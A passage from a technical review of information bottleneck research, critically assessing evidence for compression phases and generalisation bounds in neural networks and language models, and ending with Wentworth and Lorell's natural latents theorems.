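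The number of samples needed grows roughly as k²/log²k, where k is the number of states, so each extra binary unit requires nearly four times as many. Nothnagel and Geiger concluded that about 800 samples are enough for layers of up to seven units, and 10,000 for layers of up to ten. A layer of 20 binary units, a width used in an earlier study of binary networks on MNIST, would need billions.

Nothnagel and Geiger made a similar criticism of Lorenzen and colleagues, since a layer of eight units with 8 bits each has about 10¹⁹ possible states and would need about 10³⁵ samples. The criticism is fair for MNIST if the aim is to learn about digits in general. It doesn't apply to the 4,096 patterns, because running every input through the network gives H(T) exactly, whatever the width of the layer. Nothnagel and Geiger measured information on only a fifth of those patterns, so the limit of seven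 units for that dataset comes from their choice of sample.

They trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each on the 4,096 patterns, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The networks varied in shape and weight decay strength. To score compression, they took the highest estimate of I(X;T) at any epoch, subtracted the average over the last 50 epochs, and divided by the highest estimate. A large majority of the networks trained with weight decay scored at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase compression on the 4,096 patterns and CIFAR-10, but less clearly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

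Nothnagel and Geiger describe this as frequent late-stage compression, but the score doesn't measure when the fall happened. They acknowledge that it is positive whenever I(X;T) ends below its highest value, even if it rises during the last epochs. In all the runs that they plotted, the highest value came in the first epoch:

- On MNIST, a layer of ten units compressed within the first hundred epochs and ended with slightly more than 3.32 bits, the entropy of ten equally common digits. It had mostly settled into about ten patterns, apparently one for each digit.
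- On Fashion-MNIST, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer fell and later rose again, almost to the value in the layer before it.
- On CIFAR-10, information about the input fell quickly while information about the label was still rising slowly, so the compression came early in training. This network reached an accuracy of only 53%.

I(X;T) did not rise at first with binary units. A binary unit with small random weights already outputs an irregular mixture of zeros and ones, so the layer starts with many different states. But the binned estimate for a tanh layer with small random weights starts low, as it did for the single tanh neuron. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that this explains why the binned estimate rises at first in ordinary networks. If they are right, part of the early rise of I(X;T) in the 2017 plots came from the bins, just as part of the later fall did.

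The table compares the results for hidden layers, leaving out output layers, which compressed in almost every study.

| Study | Activation function | Data | How I(X;T) was found | Did it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabrié and colleagues | none (linear) | artificial, independent inputs | formula | no, it rose throughout |
| Gabrié and colleagues | ReLU, hardtanh | artificial, structured inputs | formula | yes, for most of training |
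| Chelombiev and colleagues | tanh, ELU, Swish | 4,096 patterns | adjusted bins or noise | yes, on average |
| Chelombiev and colleagues | ReLU | 4,096 patterns | adjusted bins or noise | in some runs; flat on average |
| Chelombiev and colleagues | ReLU with weight decay | 4,096 patterns | adjusted bins or noise | yes, late |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | tanh, 8-bit | 4,096 patterns | exact | only in the last hidden layer |
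| Lorenzen and colleagues | ReLU, 8-bit | 4,096 patterns | exact | no |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | ReLU, 8-bit, narrow layers | MNIST | exact for the dataset | slightly, about halfway |
| Butakov and colleagues | leaky ReLU with noise | MNIST | nearest neighbours, after compression | no clear phase |
| Nothnagel and Geiger | binary | four datasets | counting states | usually, but often from the first epoch |

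### Networks of practical size

None of these methods gives a reliable value of I(X;T) in a large image classifier. Nothnagel and Geiger expect that a better estimator could handle slightly wider layers, but not modern networks with the usual datasets.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), replaced mutual information with something they could measure at that size, namely how well a single layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. A convolutional layer processes one small patch at a time, so they only had to reconstruct patches. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder on patches from 40,000 images and tested it on patches from 8,000 others. Their measure, recoverability, is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces.

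They applied it to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, among layers with filters larger than one pixel, the decoder reproduced nearly all the variance at the start of the network but only 10% to 40% at the end. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of directions in which the patches vary, relative to the layer's number of output channels. Much of the loss therefore comes from passing a varied input through a narrow layer, and would occur without training.

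To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues took the nine networks and four others trained on CIFAR images, replaced the trained weights of one layer at a time with random ones, and gave the layer the same patches. In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained weights preserved less of the input on average than random weights. The differences were mostly small, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in ResNet18, and their sign varied between types of layer within one network.

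Recoverability can also disagree with mutual information. Spiridonov and colleagues treated the patches entering four layers of ResNet18 as normally distributed and added noise to the outputs, which gives an exact formula for the mutual information. In three of the four layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits compared with 261. Yet in two of those three layers, the trained filters had higher recoverability when there was little noise. Recoverability mostly reflects the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information also counts those in which it varies little. The mutual information values for single patches are several times larger than any that 40,000 samples could guarantee without assuming a normal distribution.

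Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained networks with networks that had random weights but did not track recoverability during training, so their results can't show whether information falls late. So the two 2026 papers' only evidence that I(X;T) falls during training comes from small layers of binary networks. In those layers, I(X;T) usually ends below its peak, but the drop often begins in the first epoch, and the results do not establish a separate compression phase after fitting.

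## Does compression explain generalisation? Revised claims, 2020 to 2026

Even if I(X;T) fell in every network during training, that would not show that the fall is why networks do well on new examples. Tishby's group had argued for this link using a bound on the generalisation gap that grows with 2^I(X;T), but their 2019 paper admitted that a network learns T from the same examples used in the bound. In 2020, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues published a counterexample showing that this dependence invalidates the argument.

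The 2019 formula fails in a simple case. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and there are far more possible inputs than training examples. After training on 3,480 examples, the encoder (the part of the network that turns X into T) outputs 1 for training inputs with label 1 and 0 for everything else. T is a single binary digit, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit, and the formula with δ = 0.05 allows a gap of about 0.03 between training and test error. But the encoder has only memorised which training inputs have label 1, so it makes no errors on the training examples and gets half of all new inputs wrong, a gap of 0.5.

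### A bound for encoders that learn

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the theorem in two steps. They started with an encoder that does not depend on the training set, such as one that engineers trained on other data and then froze. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that with high probability

gap ≤ √[ I(X;T|Y) / n ]

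where n is the number of training examples. The information now enters directly instead of as an exponent, so 12 bits count as 12 and not as 4,096. The bound also counts only the information about the input that the label does not account for. When T depends on X alone, I(X;T) = I(X;T|Y) + I(T;Y). A summary of a handwritten digit that consists of the digit itself has an I(X;T) of 3.32 bits but an I(X;T|Y) of zero, so the bound no longer penalises a network for knowing the answer.

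For an encoder φ that learns from the training set S, they proved

gap ≤ √[ ( I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) ) / n ]

again leaving out constants. The new encoder term, I(φ;S), is how much you could learn about the training set by inspecting the encoder, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn. In the memorising example, I(X;T|Y) is almost zero, but the encoder contains a list of training inputs, which takes several bits per example. I(φ;S) therefore grows in proportion to n, and the bound never shrinks, however many examples there are.

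The bound holds for every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the smallest value. At the input, the "encoder" passes X on unchanged, so I(X;T|Y) is as large as it can be, but I(φ;S), the information that the encoder's weights contain about the training set, is zero because nothing has been learned. From each layer to the next, I(X;T|Y) never increases and I(φ;S) never decreases. The bound is small if an intermediate layer has low values of both.

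Kawaguchi and colleagues assumed a bounded loss, independent examples, and finite numbers of possible inputs and encoders. The last assumption is true of anything that runs on a computer. But with a finite set of inputs, almost every tanh network gives each input its own activations, so I(X;T|Y) equals H(X|Y) in every hidden layer, before and after training. The bound is still valid for such a network, but training doesn't change this term, so the term can't explain what training achieved.

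Kawaguchi and colleagues state that controlling these terms is one way to control the gap but "not the only or necessary way". The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary training lowers either term. If a network has low values for these terms and a small gap, some other property of the network or the data may have produced both. There are also competing bounds. In *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026), the information lost in a network's irreversible steps is only one of three factors.

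### Networks of infinite width

Shwartz-Ziv also tested the link between information and generalisation with Alex Alemi, in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019). They studied networks with infinitely wide layers, trained by gradient descent in infinitely small steps on the whole training set. Such networks behave as if they were linear in their weights, which makes many quantities easy to calculate. They let T be the output of one such network, trained from random starting weights. For any given input, T follows a normal distribution across the possible starting weights, with a known mean and variance, so I(X;T) is finite.

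The experiments used data with 30 inputs and one target, all normally distributed, because the exact bottleneck curve is known in that case. T contained little information about the input even after unlimited training, and many of the networks came close to the curve if training stopped at the right time. But training longer reduced the training error to zero and made most of the networks worse on new data, so low I(X;T) did not prevent overtraining. Among the networks with an S-shaped activation function, those that kept more information overtrained more, which fits the theory better.

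This low I(X;T) comes from not knowing which network you have. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi point out that each network still gives a seemingly rich, deterministic representation of the input. Unlike in the 2017 diffusion argument, the definition of T includes the uncertainty about the weights, so the calculation describes a population of networks and does not show whether any single one compresses.

They also found that the information between the weights and the training data, a close relative of Kawaguchi's encoder term, grows without limit as training continues. Generalisation bounds that rely on it therefore eventually guarantee nothing, although networks of this kind can generalise well. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi called the work preliminary and wrote that it "challenges existing claims" about information theory and generalisation. The training had no gradient noise, so noise played no part in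 these results.

### Compression as description length

The encoder term is hard to estimate because it depends on all the networks that training might have produced. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proposed a substitute from the minimum description length principle, which says the best model is the one that minimises the total bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data with the model's help.

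Suppose Alice wants to send the labels of a training set to Bob, who already has the images and the same training program. With ten classes, she sends the first block of labels at 3.32 bits each, and both train a network on that block. Alice then encodes the next block using the network's predictions, so a label with predicted probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, or 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. Both train again on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has every label. He can then reproduce the final network without receiving its weights.

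The regret is the length of Alice's message minus the number of bits the final network would need to encode all the labels. Yang and colleagues treat it as the number of bits needed to describe the model. They proved that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, provided the network fits its labels well and its weights don't come close to revealing which labels it trained on. They can't check this condition for real networks. They also proved that the encoder term is at most a description length for the weights, so a network with a short description also has a low encoder term.

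They then turned the regret into a guarantee about test errors, but that guarantee is empty. In their proof, the message must also describe how the data is divided into training and test examples, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Even with a regret of zero, these bits alone raise the guarantee's limit on the error rate over all 60,000 images to 42% for a network without training errors. Such a network can have an error rate of at most 17%, even if it gets every test image wrong. The same calculation gives an empty guarantee for any number of examples, and also for their separate theorem about training without randomness.

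The case for regret therefore rests on their experiments. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared regret with measures that Kawaguchi and colleagues reported for a matching set of networks. The table shows how well each measure tracked the generalisation gap in the loss.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Information between all the weights and the training set | 0.47 | 0.25 |
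| I(X;T\|Y) plus the encoder term, lowest layer total | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Regret | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The sum in the theorem ranks the networks no better than the plain average of I(X;T) does, and the memorising encoder shows that this average is not a valid basis for a bound. The information estimates also use the adjusted noise of Chelombiev and colleagues, so they may reflect how tightly the activations cluster.

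Regret did best, but it is already close to a measure of generalisation. At each step, Alice needs more bits when the network predicts badly on examples it has not yet trained on. Adding up those bits and subtracting the final training loss is much like measuring the generalisation gap at a series of smaller training sets. This makes regret a useful predictor that needs no extra data, but a network's poor predictions on some unseen examples don't explain its poor predictions on others.

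### Changing what has to fall

Another response was to keep the two phases and change the quantity on the horizontal axis. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, started from synergy, the information that several inputs give together but not separately. If the label is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match, either bit alone gives no information about the label, while the two together determine it. Their objective, in the sign convention used here, is to minimise

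(1/2N) Σ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q) ] − β I(Ŷ;Y)

Xᵢ is one of N input features, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Ŷ is the network's output. Q is a version of the output reweighted to emphasise pairs of output and label that occur together more often than they would by chance.

This objective does not include a hidden layer. Its complexity term (the sum) is zero for a network that correctly reports whether two bits differ, and 0.5 bits for a network that correctly copies one of them. The original bottleneck does not distinguish between these networks, since each output contains 1 bit of information about the input.

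Westphal and colleagues compared five activation functions (tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and Swish) and estimated information by binning. The ordinary I(X;T) of the final layer fell late in training only with tanh, while the new complexity term fell with all five. The complexity term also fell in image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers, with each image first reduced to 50 numbers.

So a different quantity falls in ReLU networks, which gives no reason to think that they discard information about their inputs. In their main theorem, Westphal and colleagues also assumed perfect training accuracy, so that Q, Ŷ and Y coincide. The complexity term is then a fixed property of the dataset, with the same value for a network that has learned a general rule as for one that has memorised the labels.

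Their argument that synergy helps generalisation is partly circular. They show that, for a fixed total amount of information, a more synergistic function contains less information about the input and the noise taken separately. They link this to generalisation through the 2017 paper and Kawaguchi's bound, among others, but the 2017 claim is the one in dispute, and Kawaguchi's bound also needs the encoder term. They also report a correlation of −0.79 between synergy and the generalisation gap in networks of eight depths. However, that experiment measured how images combine with the random crops and flips used in training, which is not what the complexity term measures.

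### Tight clusters with many bits

Goldfeld and colleagues had shown that clusters tighten as information falls in noisy networks. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka, Geiger and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks with lower information also have tighter clusters than other networks. They trained about 500 networks with eight architectures on five datasets of images and news texts. All the networks contained noise to keep I(X;T) finite.

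Half of the set-ups used a training objective that penalises I(X;T|Y), and the network learned how much noise to add for each input. The other half used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number close to 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that Gaussian dropout keeps I(X;T) finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh. They measured the spread of the clusters by dividing the variance within classes by the squared distance between class centres.

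Networks with tighter clusters tended to have more information about their inputs. On training data, the rank correlation between cluster spread and information was −0.75 for networks with the penalty and −0.46 for networks with dropout. This can happen because information depends on the strength of the noise as well as the spread of the clusters. If activations of the same class lie within 0.01 of one another but the noise is only 0.0001, T can still identify the input.

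The relationship also changed sign, from −0.54 in one group of networks to 0.27 and 0.37 in two others. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well a network generalises may affect both measures, but this is a conjecture because the groups also differed in architecture and dataset. They measured the networks only at the end of training, so their result is compatible with Goldfeld's finding that the two measures decrease together within a single network whose noise stays fixed.

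Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not test in 2017 whether changing compression directly changes performance. The dropout experiments come closest to that test. Adilova and colleagues added a term to the loss that made clusters tighter or looser. The term's strength had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the spread of the clusters, but only −0.02 with training accuracy and 0.09 with the generalisation gap. Correlations near zero could miss harm at both extremes, and the experiment manipulated clustering rather than information. Still, it gives no sign that tighter clusters improve generalisation.

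### Language models and forgetting

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence about the two phases came from classifiers. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of models with 1, 7 and 32 billion weights, because its developers published copies saved at many points during training.

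Binning every unit would take too much memory, as the largest model has 5,120 activations per token in each of its 64 layers. They used this procedure instead:

1. Run 10,000 samples of web text through the model and record the activations for every token in every layer, scaled to length 1 so that only their direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
3. For each set of activations, calculate how closely it points towards each reference direction, and convert the results into 100 weights that add up to 1.
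4. Average the weights over all tokens. The entropy of this average, divided by log 100 and averaged over layers, is the estimate of H(T).
5. Do the same for each group of tokens that share a label, and subtract the weighted average of those entropies from H(T) to get the mutual information with the label.

Ideally, the label X would be the whole preceding text, and Y the whole text that follows. But almost every long text occurs only once, so the researchers used short stretches instead. At token level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. They also tried stretches of two, three and four tokens on each side.

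In the 7-billion model, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose early in training. At the token level, I(X;T) began to fall as the loss started to level off, and it fell slowly for most of the remaining training while I(T;Y) stayed high. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported the same pattern. With three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the later phase. The 32-billion model followed a similar path. The 1-billion model showed the early rise but then oscillated and moved slowly away from what Conklin and colleagues call the bound.

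Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data. Other model families fit this only partly. A 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model behaved like the small OLMo2 model, but in the Pythia family the 1.4-billion-parameter model expanded and then compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding at the end of training. They attribute this to Pythia's training data, which was about 300 billion tokens compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model.

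The estimator in effect replaces each activation with one of the 100 reference points, drawn at random with the weights as probabilities, and measures how much the drawn point reveals about the label. Apart from sampling error, the result is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and it can fall while the true value stays the same. The bound is far from tight. The highest token-level I(X;T) for any model at the end of training was about 1 bit (0.15 on a scale where 1 is log 100). Models of this kind begin by giving each token its own vector, so their early layers must contain much more than 1 bit about the current token. Conklin and colleagues say they don't claim to estimate the true entropy, only a quantity useful for comparing models on the same data.

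Because the estimator ignores length, making all the activations ten times larger does not change the result, as it could with the older methods. But adding the same large vector to every activation would make them all point in nearly the same direction, and the estimate would fall even though the differences between activations stayed the same. Conklin and colleagues found the same two-phase path with 50 reference points and with two other sources of text. Those checks rule out some sampling artefacts, but they all use the same kind of directional estimate.

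A fall in token-level I(X;T) may mean that a model is using more of its input, not forgetting it. At token level, X is only the current token. When a model reads "the capital of France is", X at the last position is the word "is". To predict the next word, the model has to make its activations there depend on "capital" and "France", and information about those words can displace information about "is". Conklin and colleagues' own comparison of models also suggests this. In better models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens before it.

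The choice of labels also affects the bound. Conklin and colleagues use the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) because the true bottleneck curve is too hard to compute for large vocabularies, and they acknowledge that the line is generally a looser bound. But the line bounds I(T;Y) only if T depends on Y through X alone. In the example, T also depends on "France", which the token-level X leaves out, so I(T;Y) could exceed I(X;T).

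Longer stretches bring T closer to depending on X alone, but they are also more likely to occur only once in a sample. If every stretch does, the labels for X and for Y each pick out a single position in the text, so the two estimates are equal and any model, trained or not, lies exactly on the line. Conklin and colleagues found that models lie closer to the line with longer stretches and attributed this to the training objective, but part of that closeness would appear for any model. They report that their estimates for stretches of up to three tokens stabilise after about 5,000 samples, and they treat the four-token estimates as noisy.

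**Performance.** The paper compared these quantities with average scores on six benchmarks for 47 finished models from six families. At token level, I(X;T) had a rank correlation of −0.38 with performance, and I(T;Y) had almost none (0.08). The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), the paper's measure of how close a model is to optimal compression, had a correlation of 0.52, but almost none (0.07) on a benchmark of following precise instructions. The best predictor overall, with a correlation of 0.76, was how much the activations revealed about which of two answers people had preferred, which is a measure of relevant information rather than compression.

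These correlations are with benchmark scores, which measure how capable a model is, whereas the question in 2017 was about the gap between performance on training examples and new ones. Language models often go through their training text only once, so nearly every passage is new to them and there is little gap to explain. Models that score well differ from others in their data and later training, and Conklin and colleagues did not alter any model's compression to see whether its scores changed.

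### The bottleneck as a training objective

The 2017 theory was about networks whose training does not reward compression, but engineers can add such a reward. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) did this in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, using an encoder that produces a distribution p(t|x) for each input and a second network that predicts Y from a random draw of T. I(X;T) is the average KL divergence between p(t|x) and p(t), the distribution of T over all inputs. Since p(t) is hard to calculate, they replaced it with a simpler distribution r(t) and penalised the average divergence from r(t). This divergence exceeds I(X;T) by exactly D[p(t)‖r(t)], so reducing it lowers an upper bound on I(X;T).

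Even this objective differs from the 1999 method, in which Tishby and colleagues assumed that T depends on Y only through X. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that the variational method also assumes that Y depends on X only through T, because the second network receives only T as input. The paper shows that one can then drop the 1999 assumption by optimising a lower bound on I(T;Y).

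If adding the penalty improves a network, that shows the penalty is useful, but not that networks without it compress or that compression is why they generalise. Similarly, weight decay often helps, but that doesn't show that networks trained without it keep their weights small. A large benefit from the penalty would count slightly against the 2017 account, since a network that already discarded everything irrelevant would have little to gain.

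Adilova and colleagues trained networks with built-in noise and a penalty that explicitly rewarded compression. Reducing the weight on compression raised accuracy on new data (a rank correlation of 0.88) and slightly widened the generalisation gap (0.21). Kawaguchi's bound would lead one to expect the wider gap, but the higher accuracy shows that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better network. The networks that the 2017 theory set out to explain had neither built-in noise nor an explicit reward for compression, so these results may not apply to them.

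## Natural latents and their exact relation to the bottleneck, 2023 to 2026

The bottleneck theory was about what one network keeps of its input. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI safety and publish mostly on the forum LessWrong, asked when a mind can be sure that one of its concepts has a counterpart in another mind that has learned about the same world. They answered it in *Natural Latents* (2025) with two short theorems about probability distributions. The theorems use the same quantities as the bottleneck, and the two formalisms are closely related.

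The question is hard because a model's predictions don't determine its concepts. Two models can make the same testable predictions with completely different internal structure, a point Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob, who predicts the same numbers equally well with a large neural network in which nothing need be labelled "bias".

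In practice, concepts do seem to match across learners. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it. Researchers can also merge separately trained neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. Wentworth had been developing the idea for some years as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information, meaning information available in many places at once, describes those abstractions mathematically. Natural latents are a version of the second claim, and the hope is that they will eventually explain the first.

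Research on natural latents has a practical motive. Interpreting a neural network requires matching its internals to human concepts. Getting an AI system to pursue human goals requires the same, because people care about things like friends and trees, not quantum fields.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same probability to every combination of values but may disagree about everything else. Each model also contains a latent variable that explains how the observations are related. Alice wants to know whether her latent is a function of Bob's. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so she needs a property of her own latent that makes this true for any latent he might have.

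A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once M is known:

I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0

A latent R is redundant if it can be worked out from either observation alone, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂:

H(R|X₁) = 0 and H(R|X₂) = 0

A natural latent, written Λ, satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions. The approximate version allows small violations, measured in bits and called the mediation error and the redundancy errors.

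Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the complete microscopic states of two chunks of the gas that are far apart. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, so temperature is redundant, to a close approximation. Temperature also mediates, because chaotic motion has wiped out any finer connection between the chunks. Once you know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give you practically no more information about the other.

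Some latents for the gas satisfy one condition but fail the other. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the 2023 post in which Wentworth and Lorell introduced the framework, gives the example of the bit "is the temperature above 50°C?". Either chunk reveals this bit, so it is redundant, but it does not mediate, because someone who knows only the bit could still learn a lot about one chunk's temperature by measuring the other. The full microscopic state of X₁ does mediate, since it includes all the information X₁ carries about X₂, but it isn't redundant, because X₂ doesn't reveal where the molecules in X₁ are.

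*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* summarizes the two conditions as a requirement that the latent contain "all and only" the information that the observations share. Mediation ensures the "all", and redundancy ensures the "only". In one of its examples, X₁ and X₂ each take one of ten values, and they are always both in the lower five or both in the upper five, with every allowed pair equally likely. The label "lower" or "upper" is an exact natural latent. Either variable determines it, and once you know it, each variable is equally likely to be any of the five remaining values, whatever the other one is. The label carries 1 bit, which equals I(X₁;X₂).

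The two observations can also be of the same system at different times. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) points out that the average energy of an isolated gas is a natural latent between its state now and its state much later, because chaos erases all other information. The post also uses dogs as an example, where the latent would be the general properties that many dogs share. Nobody has written down the distribution over dogs, so this example is still an aspiration.

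### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then M determines R. The 2023 post explains this by comparing M to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Any information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so the pipe contains it too.

When the conditions hold exactly, M determines R. Given any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given that value of M. Only a constant can be independent of itself, because learning the value of anything that varies gives you information about it. R therefore has only one value for each value of M.

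With errors, the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M satisfies

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

If the mediation error is at most ε₁ and both redundancy errors are at most ε₂, this gives the paper's bound of ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. She doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips, M is the bias and R is the median of the first batch. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known.

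The median is only approximately redundant. The first batch determines it completely and the second nearly does, but the two batches may have different medians if the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the remaining uncertainty as 0.058 bits. As a check, they noted that 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only for coins within 0.03 of fair. Those make up about 6% of the possibilities, and each contributes up to 1 bit.

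The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that this bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, which follows from the inequality above because the error for the first batch is zero. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is roughly three times too large here and the sharper one is less than 50% too large.

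The median is not a natural latent, however, because it does not mediate between the two batches. The first batch has the same median whether it contains 510 heads or 990, but those counts give very different forecasts for the second batch. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of them remain once the median is known. The example therefore illustrates the theorem about mediators and redundant variables but does not provide a latent that is both.

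### What Alice can guarantee

A natural latent is redundant, so the theorem implies that every mediator determines it. Wentworth and Lorell call this minimality, meaning that Λ is the smallest mediator and any other mediator contains all the information in Λ and possibly more. For the gas, the state of all the molecules between the two chunks may also mediate, and if it does, it determines the temperature.

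A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, a property called maximality. If you know the temperature, you know whether it is above 50°C, and you could also answer any other question that each chunk alone would be enough to answer.

If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two observations, each latent determines the other, so a natural latent is unique up to relabeling. If the latents are approximately natural, each leaves only a small amount of uncertainty about the other.

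The translatability theorem applies this to Alice's problem. When Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and both their latents mediate, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows from minimality, since Bob's latent is a mediator. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use X₁ itself as his latent. This is a valid mediator, because once you know X₁, X₂ tells you nothing more about it. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Those two facts are the definition of redundancy, and her latent mediates by assumption.

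The argument is neat, but it relies on Bob being very uncooperative. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he explains the second chunk of gas by citing the position of every molecule in the first. If Alice knew that Bob's latents had to be small, or easy to compute, she might be able to guarantee a translation for some latents that aren't natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this when they describe their conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints".

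The guarantee also runs in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. In the example of the die and the neural network, if a researcher finds a group of activations in Bob's network that approximately mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, but they may encode other things too. If the researcher instead finds activations that can be estimated from either hundred alone, the bias determines them, but they may be only a crude version of it, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. The researcher needs both properties to conclude that the activations and the bias are equivalent.

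The assumption that Bob's latent mediates is as important as the agreement about predictions. A network could predict the numbers perfectly without containing any convenient group of activations that makes the two hundreds independent. The theorem doesn't rule out such a network, and it gives no information about its internals.

### Latents with randomness in them

The 2023 version had a weaker redundancy condition. Instead of requiring each observation to determine Λ, it required that once you know either observation, the other tells you nothing more about Λ:

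I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0

This allows Λ to be partly random. The drawback is that natural latents are then unique only up to irrelevant noise. The 2023 post illustrates this with 1,000 flips of a biased coin. If the bias is a natural latent, so is the bias paired with an unrelated die roll, and so is the bias paired with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. All three give the same information about the flips, but you can't calculate the die roll from the rainfall.

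A latent with noise of this kind can't be a function of whatever latent Bob has. So the March 2025 draft of *Natural Latents* gave conditions only for when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. The September version uses the stricter redundancy condition to give conditions for when they are a function of the other's, which is a stronger and simpler guarantee. In the post that introduced the September paper, Wentworth and Lorell called an earlier write-up "mediocre", mainly because it used the random kind of latent and so needed an ugly caveat throughout.

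They had kept the random kind for generality. The switch looked safe because of a result they posted in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It was meant to show that whenever an approximate natural latent with randomness exists, an approximate one without randomness exists too. One step of the proof turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed only in August 2026. The proofs in the September paper don't depend on this result, but it affects how widely the theorems apply.

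### When an exact natural latent exists

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as a deterministic constraint between the two observations. In the ten-value example, the constraint is that both values lie in the same half. An exact natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the shared value of f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), for some f₁ and f₂ that satisfy such a constraint.

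Such a constraint makes some combinations of values impossible, as the 2023 post emphasised. If every pair of values has positive probability, then f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every x₁ and every x₂, so both functions are constant. A constant latent mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. So two dependent variables whose values can occur in any combination never have an exact natural latent.

The noisy bit from the discussion of the 1999 method has no exact natural latent. X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in ten, so all four combinations can occur and the two bits are not independent. The 2023 post gives a similar example, two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The flips are related through the bias, but one flip reveals far too little about it for even a good approximate natural latent to exist.

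In the cases that interest Wentworth and Lorell, the conditions for a natural latent therefore usually hold only approximately. Two distant chunks of gas could in principle give temperature estimates of 10°C and 20°C, but this is so unlikely that the constraint nearly holds.

### The bottleneck with an exact natural latent

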